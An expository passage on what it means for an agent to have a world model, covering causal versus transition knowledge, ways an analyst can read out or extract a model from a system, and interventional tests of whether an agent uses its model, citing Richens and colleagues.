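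Even that isn't enough if the workings of the environment change. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the light triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the light, but removing the light would silence the buzzer only in the first case. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

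The best notion for reading out a model depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Readability is enough to find out what a system is currently tracking. A Kalman filter's estimate, for example, is useful even though it fails the classical condition. If part of the system is closed when the input is cut, an analyst can run that part to learn the rule by which the system expects things to change. This doesn't work if the rule is in a readout or in a policy's choices. In that case it is better to extract the model from behavior, which may be the only option if the weights are secret. But this method recovers the environment's general rules, not the agent's present estimate of its situation.

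An explanation of success must involve something the system uses, which rules out the rock and an unused simulator. An integrator explains why the car regains its speed on a hill, but it can't predict the effects of other throttle settings. A reactive policy may succeed because the plant stores information that the policy doesn't retain, so the explanation must cover the whole control loop, as enactivists would expect.

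Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model in its policy, or whether it uses the model to plan. To find out, an analyst could change a predicted outcome inside the agent and see whether its choice changes accordingly. They warn that using such tests as evidence that a model exists risks being circular, because assuming that an agent will respond competently to these changes is close to assuming that it has a causal model. The risk is smaller if the agent's behavior has already shown that it has the knowledge, and the test only has to show whether the agent uses that knowledge through a particular part of its state.
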